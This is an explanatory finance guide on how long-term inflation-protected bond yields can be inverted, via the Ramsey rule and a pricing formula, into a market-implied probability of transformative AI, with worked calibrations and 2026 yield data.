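# How to Infer the Probability of Transformative AI from Long-Term Real Interest Rates

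## What real yields are and why transformative AI should move them

The real yield on a government bond is the yearly return an investor earns on it after inflation. Some economists treat long-term real yields as evidence of how likely investors think it is that AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, which is what "transformative AI" means here. If investors expected such AI to make everyone far richer within thirty years, or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to lend money for thirty years, and governments would have to offer a higher yield to borrow it. An economist with a model of how much this prospect should raise the yield can work backwards from the market yield to the probability it implies.

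The argument comes from a post that the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum in January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Halperin had earlier traded inflation-linked bonds at a hedge fund. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, he recalls that the post grew out of a debate with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs a hedge fund and expects rates to rise as bond traders recognize the importance of AI. Long-term real yields were low when the post appeared, and the three economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make money by betting on higher rates. They turned the post into an academic paper, which they have kept revising. *Do Markets Believe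 in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a study of how bond yields move around the release of new AI models, cites a version dated June 2026.

### Bonds, yields and inflation

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, makes a single payment at the end of its life, and its yield is the yearly growth rate that turns today's price into that payment:

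yield = (payment ÷ price)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

A bond that pays $100 in thirty years yields 3% if it costs $41.20 today and 6% if it costs $17.41. *Understanding Bond Yield and Return*, a guide from the US broker regulator FINRA, explains that price and yield always move in opposite directions. So saying that investors want a higher yield is the same as saying that they will pay less for the bond.

An ordinary bond pays a fixed number of dollars, and nobody knows what those dollars will buy in thirty years. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) mostly solve this problem. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the government adjusts the principal of these bonds in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal every six months. At maturity, it repays the greater of the adjusted and original principal. If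 prices rise by 10%, the principal of a $1,000 bond with a 2% rate becomes $1,100 and the year's interest becomes $22, which buys what $20 bought before. An investor who paid $1,000 earns 2% a year in purchasing power, whatever inflation turns out to be.

The US government first issued TIPS in 1997. For earlier periods, and for countries without such bonds, economists have to estimate the real yield by subtracting a guess at expected inflation from the yield on an ordinary bond, and the guess can be far off. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give September 2023 as an example. US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, and a crude statistical model would have projected it forward, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point is large for this purpose, because in the calibration in their original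 post, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raised the thirty-year yield by about that much. TIPS yields are also affected by other factors, such as the extra return investors want for locking money up for decades, but using them doesn't require a guess at inflation.

### Consumption now against consumption later

Lending moves consumption from one year to another. Someone who lends $100 for a year at a real yield of 3% gives up $100 worth of goods now and can buy 3% more of the same goods a year later. The real yield is thus the price, in later goods, of having goods today. Like other prices, it adjusts to balance supply and demand, in this case the amounts people want to save and to borrow. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compares saving to apples. When the supply of apples shrinks, their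 price goes up, and when people save less, the interest rate goes up.

How much people save depends partly on consumption smoothing, the wish to spread spending fairly evenly over time. This wish comes from diminishing marginal utility, meaning that an extra dollar benefits people less the more they already have. An extra $900 a month would transform the life of someone living on $100 a month but barely affect someone living on $1 million a month.

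A household that expects to be much richer therefore has little reason to save. Suppose it knows that its spending will double next year, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to it when it spends twice as much. Ignoring impatience, it will lend a dollar today only if it gets two back next year, a real yield of 100%. At any lower yield it would rather borrow against its future wealth.

Now suppose the household expects the same income next year but sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct by then. Chow and colleagues work through this case in their post. At a real yield of zero, a person who borrows $10 expects to repay only $5, because half the time nobody will be around to repay. Borrowing remains a bargain until the repayment on the $10 loan reaches $20, which is again a yield of 100%.

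Real yields should rise whether investors expect AI to make them rich or to cause human extinction, because both prospects make money in the future less valuable to them. We can therefore use yields to estimate only the combined probability of the two outcomes, not the probability of each.

Chow and colleagues define the two scenarios as follows. In the good one, AI does what people want and world output grows by 30% a year or more, which the researcher Tom Davidson called "explosive growth" in 2021. In the bad one, AI pursues goals at odds with human ones and humanity dies out. The 30% figure is a rough extrapolation. Growth was something like 0.3% a year before the industrial revolution and is around 3% now, so another tenfold increase would take it to 30%. At that pace, incomes double about every two and a half years. By comparison, China's economy grew roughly 10% a year for three decades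 during its boom, which is about as fast as sustained growth has ever been.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Real yields have tended to be higher where growth was faster, though nobody has seen growth anywhere near 30%. There is no direct evidence for the effect of expected extinction. The closest evidence is research on people whose own life expectancy changed, which Chow and colleagues collect in the post. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi and lengthened lives there, people saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around sixty years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the mechanism only indirectly, since one patient's decision to save less does not shift a national interest rate. But a dying person may still save for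 their children, and extinction would remove that motive, so these cases may understate the effect.

Expectations of transformative AI should raise real rates through borrowers as well as savers. Technology firms are already issuing very large bonds to pay for data centres, and Halperin thinks this borrowing is probably raising rates somewhat. That complicates the inference a little, because a firm can borrow heavily for AI without anyone expecting 30% growth.

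The weak points in the growth half of the argument all concern whether an extra dollar would be worth less to people in a richer world. If people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, then when growth lifts everybody equally, they will value an extra dollar as much as before and have no new reason to save less. New goods could have a similar effect. Philip Trammell has argued that money may stay valuable in a rich future because there will be much more to buy with it, such as life-extending medicine. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that this is among the two or three best objections to his thesis. He is unconvinced because new goods have not broken the link between growth and interest rates so far, and because people whose incomes grow by 30% a year could probably afford the medicine without having saved for it. The first reason seems weaker than the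 second, since the worry is that AI will bring new goods at an unusual rate. Who owns the gains also matters. In a model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. The objections about relative spending and new goods do not apply to the extinction half of the argument, because money is worth nothing to people after they die, however many goods exist.

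Real yields are easier to interpret than share prices as a measure of what investors expect from AI. Hopes and fears about AI both raise bond yields, but they can cancel out in share prices, because growth might lift shares while extinction would wipe them out. Even growth alone has an unclear effect on share prices, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. A bond's payment is fixed in advance, so a change in its price mostly reflects a change in how investors value future money.

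### The Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule, which the mathematician Frank Ramsey derived in 1928, puts these ideas into one line:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

- r is the real interest rate over some period.
- ρ (rho) is the rate of time preference, or how much less people value something merely because it comes later. It also takes in the chance that they will not live to enjoy it.
- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
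- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when the interest rate changes.

The rule follows from the household examples above. A household is content with its savings when a dollar spent today is worth exactly as much to it as the 1 + r dollars it could have next year by lending. In the standard model, the worth of an extra dollar to someone who spends C is proportional to C^(−1/σ). If spending grows by g, that worth shrinks by a factor of (1 + g)^(1/σ), and impatience shrinks it by a further 1 + ρ. To make up for both, the interest rate has to satisfy

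1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^(1/σ)

When ρ and g are small, this comes to almost the same thing as the Ramsey rule. (The version with powers also reproduces the doubling household: with g at 100%, σ at 1 and no impatience, r is 100%.)

The role of the EIS (σ) is easiest to see by rearranging the rule as g = σ × (r − ρ). If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, households plan for consumption to grow σ points faster, by spending a bit less now and more later. Households with an EIS of 2 react strongly, while those with an EIS of 0.2 hardly react, because they dislike an uneven path of consumption and accept one only for a large reward. A low EIS therefore makes the interest rate more sensitive to growth. The January 2023 post uses σ for the inverse of the EIS and so multiplies growth by it, while the later paper divides by σ, as here.

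In the standard example time preference is 1% and the EIS is 1. With growth at 2%, the rule gives

r = 1% + 2% ÷ 1 = 3%

and with growth at 30%,

r = 1% + 30% ÷ 1 = 31%.

At an interest rate of 3%, a promise of $100 of goods in thirty years sells for about $41. At 31% for the full thirty years, it would sell for three cents. Extinction risk raises the rate through ρ. A 5% chance every year that humanity dies out adds about five points, so the same economy growing at 2% would have a rate of about 8%.

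Actual yields have been far below 31%. The thirty-year US real yield was 2.75% when Halperin spoke to the Mercatus Center on 31 March 2026, and he described that as the highest in 20 or 25 years. Investors could still give transformative AI some chance, because the 31% assumes that explosive growth is certain and starts at once. An investor who thinks it has a modest chance of arriving in the 2040s would ask for a much smaller premium, and the size of that premium depends on the EIS. As the EIS rises from 0.2 to 2, the range that Chow and colleagues report, the real rate implied by certain 30% growth falls from 151% to 16%.

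### From a forecast to a yield, and from a yield to a probability

Economists can use this theory in two directions. The forward exercise starts from a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and calculates the yield investors would demand if they believed it. Chow and colleagues did this in 2023 with a published forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The forecast implied yields well above those in the market, so they concluded that investors did not share it.

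The post was more cautious about the inverse exercise, which starts from the yield and infers the probability that would produce it. It considered it reasonable to say that investors were rejecting transformative AI within ten years, but not possible to extract exact numbers for the market's forecast. A similar doubt came up that month in the comments on Sevilla (2023), *Literature review of TAI timelines*, a survey of AI forecasts by the research group Epoch. A reader asked whether anyone had extrapolated from market data. Jaime Sevilla replied on 30 January that getting a full probability distribution out of real interest rates takes several assumptions, for instance about growth after transformative AI, and that as far as he knew nobody had done it. The reader supposed that the full version was impossible and suggested aiming instead for a statement such as "less than 10% by 2030". Sevilla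 disagreed the next day, saying that one could get a market opinion by plugging a probability of doom and a long-run growth rate into the post's setup.

Many different forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive fit the same thirty-year yield. A small chance of arrival in the next few years can raise the yield as much as a larger chance near the end of the bond's life. We can infer the overall probability of arrival from one yield once we fix the growth rate after AI arrives, the share of cases that end in extinction, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), and how the chance of arrival is spread over the years. The estimate can change a great deal when these assumptions change.

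## Write the equation that links a yield to a probability

We link a yield to a probability by pricing the same bond twice, once for investors who give transformative AI no chance and once for investors who give it some. The ratio of the two prices depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive before the bond pays and how much investors would value the payment if it did.

### The price without AI

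The bond makes one payment in T years, enough to buy one unit of consumption. Its price, B, is the most an investor will give up for it now. Giving up B units costs the investor B × u′(C₀), where C₀ is spending today and u′ is marginal utility, the worth of one more unit to someone who spends that much. The unit that arrives in year T is worth u′(C_T) then, and impatience shrinks that by β^T. (β is 0.99 if time preference is 1% a year.) Nobody knows what C_T will be, so the investor averages over all the futures that seem possible, which is what E, for expectation, stands for:

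B = β^T × E[u′(C_T)] ÷ u′(C₀)

The yield is B^(−1/T) − 1, as before. Without AI, suppose spending grows at a steady rate g. As in the Ramsey rule, an extra dollar is worth C^(−1/σ), so the no-AI price is

B₀ = β^T × (1 + g)^(−T/σ)

If time preference is 1%, the EIS (σ) is 1 and growth is 1.8%, the yield is 1.018 ÷ 0.99 − 1, or 2.8%. At that yield, a bond that pays $1 in thirty years costs 43.3 cents.

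### The price with AI

Now let AI arrive in year k with some probability. The arrival rate h_k is the chance that it arrives in year k if it has not done so already. Multiplying the chances of non-arrival gives the probability that the bond pays out in a world without transformative AI:

1 − P = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

We want to find P, the probability that AI arrives within the bond's life. The probability that it arrives in year k, f_k, is the probability that it has not arrived in the first k − 1 years, multiplied by h_k.

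On arrival, humanity dies out with probability q. Otherwise growth jumps from g to G, starting in the year of arrival and lasting until the bond pays. The price is then

B = β^T × [(1 − P) × (1 + g)^(−T/σ) + (1 − q) × Σ f_k × (1 + g)^(−(k−1)/σ) × (1 + G)^(−(T−k+1)/σ)]

where Σ adds up the arrival years from 1 to T. The futures that end in extinction contribute nothing to the price, because nobody is left to spend the payment. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this breaks a rule of ordinary bond theory, which says a dollar must be worth something in every possible future. If it weren't, investors could pick up a payment in the worthless futures for free, and the standard theory assumes there are no free payments. They relax the rule to allow for extinction.

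Dividing B by B₀ removes β and most of the growth terms:

B ÷ B₀ = (1 − P) + (1 − q) × Σ f_k × x^(T−k+1), where x = ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + G))^(1/σ)

Each year of fast growth multiplies the worth of a dollar by x, relative to what it would have been without AI. If we call the second term P × m, then m is the average worth of a dollar in worlds with AI divided by its worth in worlds without. With continuously compounded yields, B is exp(−yield × T), so the ratio of the prices depends only on the excess yield:

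exp(−excess yield × T) = (1 − P) + P × m

P = (1 − exp(−excess yield × T)) ÷ (1 − m)

This is the inversion formula. A yield of y per year is ln(1 + y) when continuously compounded, so the exact excess yield is the difference between two such logarithms. Subtracting ordinary yearly yields instead makes P slightly too high. With yields of 3% and 2% on a thirty-year bond and m = 0, it gives 25.9% instead of 25.4%.

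The last two equations are more general than their derivation: they hold for any utility function and any number of AI scenarios, as long as m is the right average. This is because any set of futures divides into those where AI arrives in time and those where it doesn't, and the expected worth of a dollar is the average across the two groups, weighted by probability.

The formula does assume that investors consume as much today as they would if they had never heard of AI. Chow and colleagues (2023) make this assumption "for simplicity", and it can matter a lot. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds a model with nearly the same parameters (growth of 1.8% before AI and 30% after, log utility, β of 0.99, no extinction) but lets households change how much they save. With arrival dates based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, the thirty-year yield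 is 7.2%. Maresca then supposes that AI replaces all human labour and that households get AI workers in proportion to their wealth on the day it arrives. Households then save 80% of output, and the thirty-year yield rises to 12.2% with the same arrival dates. With m at 0, the formula gives a P of 71% for the first yield and 93% for the second, though households hold the same beliefs about AI in both cases. Maresca concedes that the saving rates are extreme. Still, a rush to own capital before AI arrives would lead us to overestimate P.

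### What a dollar is worth after AI arrives

The only unknown on the right-hand side of the formula that we can't read off a market is m. The table shows m for several simple cases, assuming an EIS of 1 and normal growth of 1.8%. The last column shows the probability that each value of m implies if a thirty-year bond has an excess yield of one percentage point and that case is the only form transformative AI could take.

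| What AI does | m | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 0 | 26% |
| 30% growth for the last 20 years of the bond's life | 0.01 | 26% |
| 30% growth for the last 10 years | 0.09 | 28% |
| 30% growth for the last 5 years | 0.29 | 37% |
| 5% growth for the last 10 years | 0.73 | 97% |
| 30% growth for the last year only | 0.78 | over 100% |
| Leaves the bondholder spending half as much as without AI | 2 | below 0 |

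Explosive growth that starts early lowers the bond's price nearly as much as extinction would. After twenty years of such growth, people are over a hundred times richer than they would have been, and an extra dollar is worth less to them than a cent would have been otherwise. If the growth is mild, or starts just before the bond pays, the dollar keeps most of its value and AI has little effect on the price. An implied probability over 100% means that even certainty about AI of that kind could not produce a one-point excess yield.

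Timing alone can therefore change the implied probability substantially. For an excess yield of 1.1 points, with explosive growth in 85% of cases and extinction in the rest, the probability is 28% if AI can only arrive in the first five years of the bond's life and 49% if it can only arrive in the last five.

The bottom row is awkward because yields fall if AI makes bondholders poorer. A dollar paid in that future is worth more to them than a dollar paid in a normal one, so they will bid up the bond's price. Andrews and Farboodi describe how this could happen while the economy booms. The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds own few shares and their wages fall. In the more recent Maresca model on Marginal Revolution, which works this way, AI pushes yields slightly down at every maturity, however fast firms adopt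 it.

The formula still works when m is above 1, but a higher probability of transformative AI then lowers the yield, so the excess yield can't be positive. If m is 2, an excess yield of minus half a point implies a 16% chance of transformative AI. Real beliefs would presumably mix the cases. Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction, a 60% chance of making an extra dollar worth only 5 cents to bondholders, and a 25% chance of making it worth $3 to them. Their m is 0.78, which is close to the value of 1 it would have if AI changed nothing. The cases where bondholders lose out count for so much because m averages how much people value an extra dollar, and people value it most when they are poor.

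### The lowest probability that fits

When m is 0, the formula shrinks to

P = 1 − exp(−excess yield × T)

Credit traders will recognize this. Chow and colleagues use a close relative of it in their paper to strip the risk of default out of government bond yields:

probability of default = 1 − exp(−S × T ÷ (1 − R))

S is the default spread, the extra yield that compensates for the risk that the borrower doesn't pay, and R is the share of the money that lenders recover if that happens. With R at 0 it is the same equation. This makes sense, since a bond that pays nothing and a bond that pays a dead investor are equally worthless. A positive m acts much like a positive recovery rate, although R sits inside the exponential and m outside it. (The two give nearly the same answer when the spread is small.)

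The default probability that a trader reads off a spread is usually higher than the real chance of default, because defaults tend to happen in bad times, when people value money more. The AI formula accounts for the value of money separately, in m, so P is supposed to be what investors actually believe.

When m is between 0 and 1, dividing by 1 − m can only raise P, so setting m = 0 gives the lowest probability that fits the yield. For a thirty-year bond, this minimum is 14% at an excess yield of half a percentage point, 26% at one point, 45% at two and 59% at three. For a ten-year bond with an excess yield of one point, it is only 10%.

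This makes it easier to rule out low probabilities than high ones. If we were confident in an excess yield of one percentage point, it would mean that investors see at least a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within thirty years, whatever we think about post-AI growth, as long as AI doesn't hurt bondholders on average. To rule out 60%, we would also have to argue that m is well below 0.57, the value at which the same yield implies 60%.

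### The 2023 calibration

For the forward exercise in their post, Chow and colleagues chose these inputs:

- Time preference is 1% and the EIS is 1.
- Output grows by 1.8% a year until AI arrives, and by 30% a year afterwards if things go well.
- There is a 15% chance that AI is misaligned and humanity dies out when it arrives, an estimate from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund.
- The arrival rate is 2% a year through 2029, 3% from 2030 to 2036 and 4% from 2037 to 2052, a smoothed version of Cotra's 2022 forecast.

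The smoothing makes the forecast a little later than the original. Cotra's median in 2022 was 2040, while these arrival rates give a median of early 2045.

With no chance of AI, the model's real yield is 2.8% at every maturity. With Cotra's dates, the thirty-year yield is 5.9%, about three percentage points higher. We can check that by hand.

The chance that AI has not arrived by the end of 2052 is 0.98^7 × 0.97^7 × 0.96^16, or 0.365, so P is 63.5%. Each year of explosive growth multiplies the worth of a dollar by 1.018 ÷ 1.30, or 0.783. An arrival in 2052 has a 1.5% chance and leaves one year of fast growth, so it adds 0.015 × 0.783 = 0.012 to the sum. An arrival in 2043 has a 2.2% chance but leaves ten such years, so it adds only 0.002, and an arrival in 2023 adds practically nothing. All thirty years together come to 0.0637. Taking off the 15% of cases that end in extinction leaves 0.054,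 and

B ÷ B₀ = 0.365 + 0.054 = 0.419

So the bond costs 18.2 cents instead of 43.3, and its yield is (1 ÷ 0.182)^(1/30) − 1, or about 5.8%.

Now run it backwards. The worth of a dollar after AI, m, is 0.054 ÷ 0.635, or 0.085. The price ratio of 0.419 corresponds to a continuously compounded excess yield of 2.9 points, and

P = (1 − 0.419) ÷ (1 − 0.085) = 63.5%

which is where we started. Someone who knew nothing about m and set it to 0 would have got 58%. About two thirds of m comes from the last five years, in which AI arrives only 8% of the time. Early arrivals hardly matter for m because they leave people so rich.

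The post also scales the Cotra arrival rates up and down to match other forecasts of the chance of arrival by 2043. The Future Fund had given a median of 20%, with thresholds of 10% and 45% on either side, and Cotra's dates match the upper threshold. The post adds two forecasts of much earlier arrival, in which AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten or five years and the arrival rate stays the same afterwards. In the table, m and the chance of arrival within thirty years are calculated from the arrival rates.

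| Forecast | Chance by 2043 | Chance within 30 years | m | Rise in thirty-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, lower threshold | 10% | 16% | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Future Fund, median | 20% | 31% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Cotra 2022 | 45% | 63% | 0.09 | about 3 |
| Even odds by 2032 | 75% | 88% | 0.04 | 6.5 |
| Even odds by 2027 | 94% | 98% | 0.01 | 13.0 |

(The hand calculation gives 6.4 and 12.7 for the last two, so there may be some small difference in how the post's spreadsheet counts the years.)

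A thirty-year bond yield gives the chance of transformative AI within thirty years. In the middle case, that chance is 31%, while the chance by 2043 is 20%. Calculating the 2043 figure requires an assumption about how the chance of arrival is spread over the thirty years.

The calculation is slightly circular because we need m to find P, but m depends on the arrival rates, which depend on P. In the table, m stays near 0.1 for every forecast up to Cotra's, so 0.1 is a good enough guess for a first pass. The spreadsheet can then refine it.

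The yield rises faster as the probability approaches 100%. With m at 0.1, going from no chance of AI to a 10% chance within thirty years adds 0.3 percentage points to the yield, while going from 80% to 90% adds 1.3. An error in the excess yield therefore changes the inferred probability most when the probability is low. A half-point error shifts the estimate by about 15 percentage points if the true probability is near zero, and by under 4 if it is near 85%.

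This is also why Chow and colleagues felt safe ruling out the fastest forecasts. The thirty-year yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real yields in their data had never passed 5%, so a thirteen-point rise clearly hadn't happened, whatever the exact no-AI yield. For slower forecasts, the result depends heavily on the choice of no-AI yield. The model's own figure of 2.8% is higher than the actual yield, and using it with m at 0.1 gives a probability of transformative AI of minus 48% at the end of 2022. The post calls the overprediction a known problem of such a simple model and argues that the difference between the two model yields is still informative. That is reasonable for the forward exercise, but the inverse one needs a no-AI yield from another source.

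Chow and colleagues made two other choices that affect these results. They set the EIS to 1, and they included no future worse than today except extinction, though they tried adding a chance of stagnation as a check. In the formula, both choices change m or the no-AI yield.

### Why good AI and fatal AI look the same

In the same post, Chow and colleagues raise the chance that AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% while holding Cotra's dates fixed. The thirty-year yield rises from 5.8% to 6.3%.

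The hand calculation shows why the yield moves so little. If AI always goes well, the dollar that the bond pays is worth on average 10 cents in the worlds where AI has arrived. If AI always kills everyone, it is worth nothing. Switching from certain success to certain extinction therefore removes only 10 cents of value, and only in the 63.5% of worlds where AI arrives. B ÷ B₀ falls from 0.429 to 0.365, a drop of 15%, which over thirty years adds about half a percentage point to the annual yield.

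An error of half a point in the no-AI yield would be much larger than that difference. Andrews and Farboodi model the good and the fatal outcome as one event, a date after which owning assets no longer affects anyone's welfare. They point out that bond prices are the same whether that date marks an existential disaster or the start of unlimited consumption.

But this depends on very fast growth after AI. If growth were 10% a year, the pace of China's boom, the dollar would still be worth about 35 cents in the good case, and the yield would range from 4.7% if misalignment were impossible to 6.3% if it were certain.

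If the objection about new goods is right, people in a booming economy would want an extra dollar as much as they do now. The good case would then have an m of 1 and drop out of the calculation, so the yield would reflect only the chance that AI kills everyone. On Cotra's dates, with a 15% chance of misalignment, the thirty-year yield would rise by 0.3 percentage points instead of three.

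## Choose the bond, the maturity and the date

The inversion formula requires the yield on a bond that makes a single inflation-proof payment in year T. Governments and news sites quote yields on bonds that also pay interest along the way, so those yields need adjusting before they go into the formula. The maturity and date you choose also change the answer, in some cases by more than ten percentage points.

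### Where to get real yields

The United States has two main series, the first of which is official. The U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) explains that the department draws a curve each trading day through the prices of the most recently auctioned TIPS and reads off yields at 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years. The thirty-year figure goes back only to February 2010, when the Treasury resumed selling thirty-year TIPS. It stopped selling twenty-year TIPS at about the same time, so the twenty-year figure is now read from the curve between bonds of other maturities.

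Staff at the Federal Reserve produce the second series by fitting a smooth curve to nearly all TIPS. Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright (2008), in *The TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation*, describe the method. They assume that the interest rate for a moment n years ahead, f(n), has the form

f(n) = β₀ + β₁ × exp(−n/τ₁) + β₂ × (n/τ₁) × exp(−n/τ₁) + β₃ × (n/τ₂) × exp(−n/τ₂)

and choose the six parameters (four βs and two τs) that bring the predicted bond prices closest to the real ones. The average of f from now to year n is then the yield on a single payment in year n, which is what the inversion formula needs. The published yields cover every whole year from 2 to 20. For a thirty-year yield, one has to put n = 30 into the equation with that day's parameters. According to the Federal Reserve's *TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation*, staff usually update the data once a week and may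 revise them, because the curve is a research product and not an official statistic.

Neither series gives much information about the next year or two. TIPS payments follow consumer prices with a lag of about two and a half months, which makes the prices of bonds close to maturity erratic. So Gürkaynak and colleagues drop any bond with less than 18 months left.

For horizons beyond thirty years, the usual choice is British index-linked gilts, some of which mature in the 2070s. The Bank of England publishes single-payment real yields from them out to forty years. But these gilts are linked to the retail prices index, which has usually risen faster than the consumer prices index used for TIPS, so a British real yield is lower than an American one for the same underlying return. The retail index will also be calculated differently from 2030, so the payments on a long gilt bought now will depend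 on both methods. We use TIPS from here on.

### Par yields and zero-coupon yields

The Treasury's figures are par yields. A par yield is the interest rate a new bond would have to pay for its price to equal its face value. On 2 December 2026 the thirty-year par real yield was 3.28%, so a new $100 bond would pay $1.64 every six months, sixty times, and then the $100, all adjusted for inflation. At that day's prices, only about $36 of the bond's price is for the final $100. The rest is for the interest payments, half of which arrive within fifteen years.

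The par yield therefore blends the yields for many dates. When yields are higher at longer maturities, as they are now, the par yield is lower than the zero-coupon yield, which is the yield on the final payment alone. The zero-coupon yield is the right one for the formula because P is the chance of AI arriving before one particular date.

To get from one to the other, work outwards from the shortest maturity. Let d be the price today of one inflation-proof dollar at a given date, c the par yield for that date, and S the sum of the prices of a dollar at all earlier interest dates. The par bond costs $1 and pays c/2 at each earlier date and 1 + c/2 at the end, so

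d = (1 − c/2 × S) ÷ (1 + c/2)

Each d then goes into S for the next date. If we draw straight lines between the Treasury's five maturities (and keep the par yield flat below five years), S comes to 38.37 by the last step for the thirty-year bond, and

d = (1 − 0.0164 × 38.37) ÷ 1.0164 = 0.365

A dollar payable in December 2056 cost 36.5 cents, which implies a continuously compounded yield of 3.36%. The table shows the same calculation for the other maturities. Its par yields come from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026), a daily release that reprints the Treasury's numbers.

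| Years | Par yield, 4 August | Par yield, 2 December | Price of $1, 2 December | Zero-coupon yield, 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.14% | 2.72% | 87.4 cents | 2.70% |
| 7 | 2.26% | 2.81% | 82.2 cents | 2.80% |
| 10 | 2.40% | 2.91% | 74.8 cents | 2.91% |
| 20 | 2.75% | 3.14% | 53.0 cents | 3.17% |
| 30 | 2.96% | 3.28% | 36.5 cents | 3.36% |

The Treasury's par yields look closer to the yields in the last column than they are, because par yields are compounded twice a year and those in the last column are compounded continuously. With continuous compounding, the thirty-year par yield is 3.25%, which is 0.11 percentage points too low. Over thirty years, that error would lower the implied probability by about three percentage points. At ten years, the error is too small to matter.

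### How far yields have risen

*Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives monthly averages of the thirty-year par real yield since 2010. The yield began at 2.16%, fell below zero in the pandemic, reached its low of −0.44% in November 2021 and was still −0.08% in March 2022. It rose to 1.40% by December 2022 and 2.73% by May 2026, the highest monthly average to that point. The 3.28% yield on 2 December is higher still.

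The premise of the 2023 argument, that long-term real yields were low, no longer holds. Chow and colleagues worked from a yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and it has since risen by about 1.7 points. In their calibration, a rise of that size corresponds to a 31% to 63% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, but AI didn't necessarily cause the rise. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the year's rise in ten-year Treasury yields was in real yields, not expected inflation. Baker (2026), in *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High, and It’s Not Inflation*, lists government deficits and borrowing to build data centres among the possible causes.

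A no-AI yield of 2.8% and m at 0.1 gave an impossible probability of minus 48% for the end of 2022. With the higher December 2026 yield, the same inputs give 18%. The 18% deserves little weight, because the 2.8% comes from the simple model itself.

The choice of date also matters. The 1.6% in the 2023 post was a year-end reading, and the average for that December was 0.2 points lower, a difference of about six percentage points in the probability over thirty years. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reported that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November. If the no-AI yield did not change, the lowest probability that fits the ten-year yield rose by nearly three percentage points in ten days. Investors are unlikely to have changed their minds about AI that fast, and a monthly average would smooth out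 some of the movement. A single recent day better shows where yields stand after a quick rise, and the November rise has lasted so far. Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, put the ten-year yield at 2.95% on 6 December.

### What a longer horizon does

Excess yield accumulates over a bond's life, so one percentage point of it implies a higher probability at a longer maturity. The table gives the minimum probability, with m set to 0, and then the probability calculated from the 2023 inputs, with the chance of arrival spread evenly over the bond's life.

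| Years to payment | Lowest probability for a one-point excess yield | m | Probability with that m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.43 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 0.28 | 13% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.15 | 21% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.10 | 29% |

If the true probability is near zero, a one-point error in the no-AI yield therefore shifts the implied probability by 13 percentage points at ten years and 29 at thirty. The smaller shift at ten years doesn't make short bonds much more reliable. When m is 0, the excess yield is almost exactly the arrival rate at any maturity, so a one-point error in the yield produces an error of about 1% a year in the arrival rate on any bond. The thirty-year probability is more uncertain only because that error accumulates over thirty years.

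If anything, long-term yields respond slightly more to the chance of AI. A steady 1% arrival rate adds about 0.9 percentage points to the thirty-year yield but only 0.7 to the ten-year yield. If AI arrives only a few years before a bond matures, the boom doesn't have time to make people rich by then, and those last few years are a larger share of a short bond's life.

The best maturity is usually the one that matches the date in the question. Many forecasts are for 2043, and the seventeen-year zero-coupon yield can be used to estimate the probability of transformative AI by then without assuming how its arrival is spread between 2043 and 2056. The straight-line method gives a seventeen-year yield of 3.09% on 2 December, and the Federal Reserve's fitted series includes that maturity.

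### The rate between 2036 and 2056

Two zero-coupon yields together tell us about the years between their maturities. Suppose an investor on 2 December buys a promise of $1 in 2056 for 36.5 cents and pays for it by selling a promise of 48.8 cents in 2036, which also fetches 36.5 cents. No money changes hands today. The investor has locked in a loan that starts in 2036, at 48.8 cents, and returns $1 in 2056. The interest rate on it is the forward rate:

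forward rate = (30 × y₃₀ − 10 × y₁₀) ÷ 20 = (30 × 3.362% − 10 × 2.905%) ÷ 20 = 3.59%

Here y₃₀ and y₁₀ are the continuously compounded zero-coupon yields. Because whatever happens before 2036 affects both bonds, it should largely cancel out.

With m at 0 it cancels exactly. The thirty-year price ratio is then the chance of no AI by 2056, the ten-year ratio is the chance of no AI by 2036, and dividing one by the other gives

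exp(−20 × excess forward rate) = (1 − h₁₁) × (1 − h₁₂) × … × (1 − h₃₀)

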